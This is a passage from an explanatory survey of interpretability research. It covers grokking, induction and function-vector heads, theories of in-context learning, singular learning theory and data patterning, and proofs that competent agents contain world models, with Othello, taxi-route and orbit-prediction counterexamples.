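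Running the network on every possible input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding, but takes the most computation. An explanation allows shortcuts, for example by showing that the order of the inputs hardly matters, so the program can skip most of the orderings. But the proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, so a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee.

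Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that a single attention head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three pathways and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
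| Also use the explanation of how the pathways work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third shows that the explanation is incomplete. The networks get 99.9% of inputs right, but the researchers understood the pathways only well enough to guarantee 70%.

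Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to modular addition. Earlier work had described what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. They found that the neurons for each frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and that adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Here s is half the summed angle of a and b, t is the angle of c, and φ runs once around the circle. ReLU, the neurons' nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. Together, the neurons convert the half-angle of the midpoint into the full angle the network needs.

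The network's actual error in approximating the integral was 3% to 5%. Without checking every input, Yip and colleagues could guarantee only an upper bound of 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% is informative, so this supports their account, but the bound is more than ten times the actual error. They attribute the gap to errors partly cancelling between neighbouring neurons, an effect they could not calculate efficiently.

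The same problem makes the method hard to scale up. Every part of a network has some leftover activity that looks like noise. If nobody knows how the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next, the proof has to use the worst case at every stage. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case estimates can grow so quickly from part to part that the guarantee becomes useless, even when the real noise is small.

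A failed proof can still be useful as a sign that the explanation is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* could not obtain a guarantee for some networks, and further checks showed that the explanation didn't fit many of them.

### Why generalisation comes so late

Most theories of the delay start from the fact that memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data. Memorising takes larger weights, because the network must store each example separately. Once the training loss is close to zero, the data has little further effect on the weights, and weight decay slowly moves the network towards the solution with smaller weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the network never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions).

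Varma and others used this idea to make two new predictions in 2023, and according to Barez and colleagues, experiments confirmed both. Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, while the general method does not. A network that has generalised should therefore go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough dataset, which they called ungrokking. On a dataset of intermediate size, where the two methods are about equally efficient, a network should generalise only partly.

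*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) isolates the effect of shrinking weights. In a simulation of a network that had already memorised its examples, the training loss stayed at exactly zero while the weights shrank. The network still began to generalise after about 1,000 steps, and the circles also appeared.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, put a number on the delay. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The time needed to shrink from one size to another is therefore proportional to:

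(1/ηλ) × ln(V_mem/V_gen)

V_mem is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised the data, and V_gen is the sum after it has generalised. In 293 training runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both η and λ, as the formula predicts. The theory also predicts no delay when memorising doesn't take larger weights than generalising. Checking whether a few bits contain an odd number of ones is a task of this kind, and in all 15 runs on it the networks memorised and generalised at the same time. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports the same result.

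The formula predicts how the delay changes better than how long it lasts. Truong and colleagues measured ratios of V_mem to V_gen between 7.5 and 28.5. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, where ηλ is 0.001, those ratios would give a delay of about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, but the actual delay was at least 8,000. The law doesn't specify a constant factor, so this difference doesn't contradict it. A separate method for predicting the delay at the moment of memorisation was off by 35% on average.

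Weight decay may also have to exceed a threshold for the circular structure to form at all, according to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026). This is compatible with the delay law, since Truong and colleagues assume that the decay is neither too weak nor too strong.

Other researchers describe the delay as a late switch from lazy to rich training. This fits the weight-decay theory reasonably well, because a network in lazy training has not yet formed the internal features the general solution needs. He and colleagues similarly find that weight decay first removes leftover noise and then refines the features.

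Grokking may not always have the same cause. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods without neurons or circuits. They suggest that it can happen wherever the search for a solution depends on both the solution's error and its complexity.

The long delay also depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used a theory based on the size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test performance disappeared when they trained the network on enough examples. Changes to the architecture can also shorten the delay. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) cites one that keeps the residual stream on the surface of a sphere.

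### What made the network explainable

This network has only 12,769 possible inputs, each with one right answer, so researchers can check any claim about it on all of them. The existing mathematics of repeating patterns also happened to fit the task, because adding a number modulo 113 amounts to a rotation. Yip and colleagues could train a network in about 12 minutes on a single graphics card, so they repeated their analysis on 150 more. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as their explanation requires.

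However, McCracken and colleagues do not know why networks with a trainable embedding use only a few frequencies when simpler networks use all of them, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

A language model has none of these advantages. Nobody can list its possible inputs, and most of them have no single right answer. Researchers do not know in advance which mathematical patterns to look for, and even for ordinary addition a production model uses a different mix of methods. Removing everything outside the circuit, the most convincing experiment on the small network, is also much harder to interpret in a large model. Everything outside the small network's five frequencies was noise, but the rest of a language model includes the parts it uses for everything else it does, some of which may also contribute to the behaviour under study.

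Grokking may be uncommon in pretraining. The small network trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, and began to generalise long after it had memorised them. A large language model sees most of its text only about once, so it has much less opportunity to memorise everything first. Its abilities could still develop gradually before they show up in test scores, but researchers would need to know the finished circuit before they could measure that as Nanda and colleagues did.

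## Learning from examples in the prompt

Given the text "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late". Its developers did not train it on lists in this format, and the prompt does not change its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lets people use one model for translation, arithmetic or sorting messages without retraining it. Unlike the modular addition network, which only had to store a method for one task, a model that learns in context must also work out which task the prompt calls for.

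### The induction circuit

The best-understood part of the mechanism is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Suppose that a story mentions "Nora Quill" and later reaches the word "Nora" again. The circuit predicts "Quill" in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information one position forward. At "Quill", it adds a record to the residual stream that the token before was "Nora".
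2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Nora" produces a query that matches this record. Its attention therefore falls on "Quill", and it copies that token's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of "Quill".

The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer model can't follow it, because the key at "Quill" would contain no information about the previous token.

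In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that makes good use of context should predict later tokens better. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

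Induction heads formed in the same window, the only part of training with a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed neither change. The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads would cause. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted "Dursley" instead.

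Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each key include part of the previous token's key, which makes the first step of the circuit unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed attention heads one at a time from small models. In the small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

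The evidence is weaker for larger models. If a model has MLPs, in-context learning can also come from interactions between them and the heads, which makes ablations harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, they relied on timing, sometimes with only 15 snapshots of training, and on examples of individual heads. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category in an invented classification task.

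These examples suggest that the circuit can match meanings as well as exact tokens, but they don't show how much of a large model's ability depends on it. Olsson and colleagues point out that the window might be when models first learn to combine heads from different layers, in which case induction heads would be one of several mechanisms that appear together.

### Heads that carry the task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compare induction heads with a second kind, function-vector heads, which other researchers identified in 2023. To find function-vector heads, they average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If this makes the right answer more likely, the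 head carries information about the task itself.

Yin and Steinhardt ranked the attention heads of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on both measures. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on each measure had none in common. But the two measures were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry the task. Earlier ablations had not accounted for this.

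They therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did, whereas removing function-vector heads lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

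The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads for their attention patterns. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by measuring accuracy on different tasks from those they used to find the heads. Their conclusion also contradicts the earlier measurements less than it seems to, because researchers had been using the name "in-context learning" for two capabilities, one measured by few-shot accuracy and the other by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Induction heads mattered more on the loss measure in most of the models, though their lead shrank with model size.

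The two kinds of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. A direct test would be to stop induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

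### Bayesian inference or gradient descent

Identifying the heads does not settle what the model computes from the examples. According to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), it works out which of the tasks or topics from its training would best account for the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

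Here c is a hidden concept, such as "pairs of antonyms". Each example lowers the probability of concepts that fit it badly. Xie and colleagues argue that models learn this skill from ordinary documents, because a document tends to keep to one topic and format, and a model that infers them early predicts the rest better. They built a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and models trained on it learned in context.

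Others proposed that the model runs a small training procedure inside a single pass. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how one attention layer could do this for linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i), where y_i = w·x_i for some unknown w, and the model has to predict y for a new x. If we start from w = 0 and take one gradient step on the squared error with learning rate η, the prediction becomes:

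ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

An attention head computes the same kind of sum, with x as the query, the x_i as the keys and the y_i as the values. It differs from a standard head only in that its weights don't have to add up to one.

This shows that a layer could perform gradient descent, but training might not produce such a layer. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, and its predictions were almost identical. Mixing the trained weights with the constructed ones also left the loss unchanged, which is good evidence that the two solutions are the same.

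The match is less exact in larger networks. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers outperform plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers resembled gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. Very wide and deep transformers approached the Bayesian answer. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that they changed its output probabilities in different ways. The simple equivalence may therefore hold only for networks trained on regression problems.

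The two theories are compatible. The Bayesian account specifies the answer a model should reach, and gradient descent is one way of reaching it. For example, ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer when the unknown w comes from a bell curve, and gradient descent with a suitable penalty on large weights gives the same answer. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) combines the two theories by describing inference as a procedure spread over many layers, and includes function vectors in that procedure. But its theory doesn't cover the standard form of attention, which induction heads depend on.

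### Training data that produces the ability

The Bayesian account makes a prediction that researchers can test. If a model has seen only a fixed set of tasks, it should treat every prompt as one of them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems drawn from exactly M different values of w. A model that knows only those values should give the estimate:

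ŵ = Σ_i w_i e^(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ_i e^(−E_i/2σ²)

E_i is the total squared error of candidate w_i on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A model prepared for any w should use ridge regression instead:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a model was trained only on lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a line with a slope of 5. With σ² = 0.25 and one example, x = 1 and y = 5, the first formula gives 3.00 and the second, ridge regression, gives 4.00. After 16 such examples, the first still gives 3.00, while ridge regression gives 4.92.

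With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers followed the first formula and failed on new tasks. Their behaviour changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more training on the same tasks moved a model towards the first formula, while above it, more training moved the model towards ridge regression and it solved new tasks almost perfectly. The shift towards ridge regression was surprising because the first formula would have given a lower training loss.

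The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of inputs, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Raventós and colleagues warn that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so we can't say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

Other properties of the training data matter besides diversity. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled characters and a ninth for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or look for it in the sequence. The test of in-context learning used new characters with arbitrary labels, which made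 memorising useless.

In-context learning improved when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character to be labelled appeared several times in the same sequence. It also improved when the training data included more characters and when a character's label could vary between sequences. All these changes make the context more useful relative to memorisation. Text has similar properties, since a rare name tends to recur within a document and many words change meaning with context.

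Most of these changes made the networks worse at remembering labels. The networks kept both abilities when character frequencies were skewed, with the k-th most common character appearing in proportion to 1/k, which is roughly how words are distributed in language. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time, failed to learn in context on the same data, though they did learn in context on the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues.

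In some of Chan's experiments, in-context learning appeared and then faded as the network memorised more labels. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both this fading and the diversity threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network as a weighted mixture of a memorising predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalising one. Training shifts the balance between the two according to how well each fits the data and how complex it is. The memorising predictor fits better but becomes more complex with every task. A network therefore generalises early on, and may switch to memorising once it has seen enough data for the better fit to outweigh the complexity.

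With three fitted constants, this account predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training almost perfectly, including under conditions not used for fitting. But it doesn't examine the weights, so it can't identify which parts of a network produce those outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found such parts in a related task, where each token depends only on the one before. Their networks used different subcircuits for memorising and generalising.

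### Measuring complexity during training

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, derives a similar trade-off between fit and complexity from the geometry of the loss. It considers an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives every region of possible weights a probability proportional to e^(−F). F is the free energy of the region, and for large n it is approximately:

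F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced as a measure of complexity for neural networks. It is defined using the set of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

If a network has d weights and changing any of them in any combination raises the loss, λ is d/2. In most networks, some combinations of changes don't raise the loss. In the two-weight example from the theory of linear networks, the output depends only on the product pq, so it stays the same if p grows and q shrinks in proportion. Only one direction of change affects the output, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A low λ thus means that many different settings of the weights work equally well, and such a solution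 counts as simple in this theory.

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.48 and a λ of 40. The simple solution has the lower free energy up to about 14,400 examples. Beyond that, the complex one has the lower free energy, because nL grows faster than log n. The learner then switches abruptly to the complex solution.

Real training is not Bayesian, so researchers use this as a guide to what they might find. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. To estimate it, they start from the current weights, let them wander under noisy gradient steps that keep them close by, and measure how much the loss rises on average. They used the plateaus in λ to divide training into five stages,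 then looked for changes in each:

| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | prediction from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | use of word position, and common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads and in-context learning |
| after 17,000 | no major change identified |

The estimates separated the formation of the circuit's two parts without using any information about the circuit, whereas the progress measures for modular addition required researchers to know the mechanism first. But a plateau indicates only that something has changed. Hoogland and colleagues still had to work out what had changed, and they could not do so for the last stage. They also caution that they have not shown a causal link between λ and the model's structure.

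In the theory's standard example, complexity rises as loss falls, but the experiments also found periods when λ fell. This happened in the language model while the previous-token heads formed, and late in the training of a second transformer, which learned regression in context. As that second network improved on typical inputs, it became worse on unusually large ones.

### Controlling a circuit through the data

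In *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), two of the researchers from that study try to use the same theory to control models. They start from a structure they want a model to have and calculate which training data would produce it.

Their basic quantity is a susceptibility. For one attention head and one token of text, it estimates how the head's slack would change if that token counted slightly more in training. If χ is the table of all the susceptibilities, then a small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the model's internal structure by dμ = χ dh. To get a desired change in structure, they invert this relation:

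dh = χ⁺ dμ

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a standard way of inverting a table that isn't square. It picks the smallest change to the data that should have the desired effect.

Wang and Murfet tested this on the architecture that Hoogland and colleagues had used, which has 16 attention heads. The second-strongest pattern in the table linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as the second appearance of a rare biological term. They multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and for each value trained four models from different random starts.

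With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual and became stronger. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. These results are better evidence of a causal link between the data and the circuit than the timing of a plateau is.

The susceptibilities may not have been necessary, since someone who already knew about induction heads could have picked out repeated sequences by hand. The intervention also had side effects. All the reweighted models that Wang and Murfet checked, including those with stronger induction heads, had a higher loss on the original data than the normal model. Removing the circuit changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

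A second experiment is more relevant to controlling what a model learns. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "(())". The training data left out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not nested. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of bracket, much as the fish classifier could rely on fins or fingers. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned.

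They used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| Extra examples chosen to favour counting | 0.4% |
| Extra examples chosen to favour nesting | 50% |

After the first intervention, all 100 networks learned to count, as planned. The second moved the average in the right direction but left many networks counting. The added examples were expected to raise λ for counting, but they worked instead by lowering it for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

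They therefore achieved control in only one direction. The direction that failed is the one a developer would want, since counting is the shortcut. Another drawback is that calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

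If patterning does come to require fewer resources, it could test whether function-vector heads need induction heads to develop first. The test would need a much larger model than Wang and Murfet's, because function-vector heads were still weak in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt studied, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

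## Does competence require an internal model of the world?

The explanations so far start from a particular network or training method. Another approach is to prove that any system that performs well enough must contain a certain structure, whatever its design. If such a proof applied to a commercial model, outsiders could learn something about its internals just by testing what it can do.

The structure in these proofs is a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term's meaning remains surprisingly ambiguous, and much of the apparent disagreement about world models comes from that ambiguity. In the main theorem, a world model is a list of estimates of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and possible s′.

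### An older theorem that proved too little

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action instead of a random one. This set of responses hardly counts as a model, because the agent could take the same action in every state.

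In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) gives the example of a thermostat. It controls a room's temperature by comparing that temperature with a set point, and it does not need to predict what the heating will do.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume a more competent agent, which lets them derive a more meaningful model. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state exactly, has at least two actions and never acts at random. Its goals consist of up to n steps in a set order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and some goals offer a choice between several such sequences.

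The agent is competent if, on every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. With δ = 0.1, it must do at least 90% as well as a perfect agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time. An overseer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. With its first action, the agent commits to the door opening either at most r times in ten pushes or more than r times. The agent then has to make the ten pushes.

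The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 or less and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. Someone who sees it switch at 3 can conclude, without watching the door, that it opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range would be about a tenth as wide. An agent with δ = 0.4 might already switch at 2, because 38% is more than 60% of the best available chance, 62%, so an observer learns less from its choices.

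For P = 0.3, the theorem limits the error to:

| Allowed shortfall δ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Success on longer goals is stronger evidence of an accurate world model than a higher success rate. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals with 1,000 steps must still have a fairly accurate model. But a thermostat's goals concern only the very next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

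The guarantee is weak for rare events, so a competent agent could be badly wrong about the probability of an unlikely accident. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 100, the error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

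The variety of goals is essential. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for a single reward carries S log₂ A bits of information about an environment with S states and A actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities.

The door goals are almost direct questions about probabilities, so it's no surprise that good answers reveal them. Cifuentes (2026) observes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent given such goals only needs to work out which option is more likely. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, and Cifuentes has proved a version of the result that needs only goals with two alternative sequences. But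 nobody has shown that competence at ordinary work, such as writing software, implies competence at goals like these.

### When the agent cannot see everything

Real agents often act with some randomness, fail badly at some tasks and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for all three by turning prediction into betting. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, and m is the distance between p and ½, then an agent that makes the worse bet with probability w falls short of the best success rate by a fraction:

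δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

When p is 0.9, an agent with a shortfall of 5% makes the wrong bet less than 6% of the time. Nayebi limits only the average shortfall over many bets, so the agent can do badly on some of them.

The same reasoning shows that the agent needs a memory. Suppose a robot saw someone either lock a door or leave it closed but unlocked. The door now looks the same in both cases, but it has a 10% chance of opening if it was locked and a 90% chance if it wasn't. If the robot's memory is also the same in both cases, it has to make the same bet on whether the door will open, and its average shortfall is 44% whatever it does. A robot with a low average shortfall must therefore usually remember which it saw.

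These bets do not reveal the agent's exact predictions, since an agent that gives an event a 60% chance and one that gives it a 90% chance both bet yes. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds. With K different lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average shortfall δ of 1%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

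The recovered model predicts only what the agent will observe. It can't include the hidden rules behind the observations, because different rules can produce the same observations. Cifuentes extended the original theorem to hidden states, but only for goals that refer to those states directly, and an agent might achieve such a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also recover a model of the observations, assuming the environment can return to its starting point between trials.

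### Othello boards and ideal beliefs

Researchers can also look for a world model directly, by training a network on data from a world they fully understand. Li and colleagues did this with Othello, a board game on an 8-by-8 grid. They trained transformers to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing them a board. Probes could read the contents of the squares from the activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, which suggests that the networks were using their record of the board.

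The results of such probes depend on the description used. In a separate study of Othello networks, Nanda and others got different results when they described the squares by colour rather than relative to the player to move.

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board position. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied worlds where an observer can only estimate the hidden state. One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts with no idea of their place in the cycle and sees a 1 should assign probability ⅔ to the next digit being the random one and ⅓ to it being the fixed 0. After a second 1, the observer can be certain that the next digit is 0.

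Each such belief is a list of probabilities. With three hidden states, the list corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues chose a process for which an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. They trained a transformer on sequences from the process and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number activations to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

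A flexible enough map might produce almost any picture, so the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The mapped points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle. In a separate test, they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs with their correct beliefs, and the fractal still appeared when they applied the map to the rest.

A second process repeatedly produces two random bits and a third that depends on both. Many different beliefs about this process lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it did not need to predict the next bit, presumably because situations with the same next-bit prediction can require different predictions later. This information was spread across the layers, and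 Shai and colleagues could recover it only by combining activations from all of them.

The match is impressive because the theory predicted a complicated shape before anyone looked inside the network. But the linear map is a probe, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs as an ideal observer would. The processes they studied also had only three to five hidden states, and for natural language an exact list of beliefs would need more numbers than the residual stream has.

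### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". Each transformer was trained on one kind of route: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, or random walks. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the transformer trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

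However, making legal moves is weak evidence of an internal model of the world. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different situations, it should recognise the continuations that are possible after only one of them. They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones.

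| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same-situation test | Different-situation test | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even for the network trained on random walks, Vafa and colleagues could reconstruct a map from its routes only by adding streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors gave a much more accurate reconstruction, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

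The tests also distinguished between two of the Othello networks that had scored about equally on the older checks. The one trained on synthetic games passed, while the one trained on championship games failed and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves.

### Orbits without gravity

The second counterexample comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already represented Newton's law should have learned the task easily.

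They also searched for a formula that would describe the predicted forces. They found a different nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned only an imprecise map of space, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

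Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. Networks given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the networks encoded the forces almost perfectly. The first kind of network resembles Kepler's description of orbits, and the second resembles Newton's. The Keplerian networks also made better long-range predictions, so training did not favor learning the forces. The evidence for both kinds of encoding comes only from probes.

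### Whether the theorem and the counterexamples conflict

Richens and colleagues assume competence at a wide range of goals, but the taxi networks were good at one task, driving without interruptions. If the theorem is right, an agent with a badly wrong map must fail at some goals, and these networks did fail when they met detours. The network trained on the widest variety of routes had the best map and handled detours best. The taxi study supports the idea behind the theorem but does not test the theorem's error bound.

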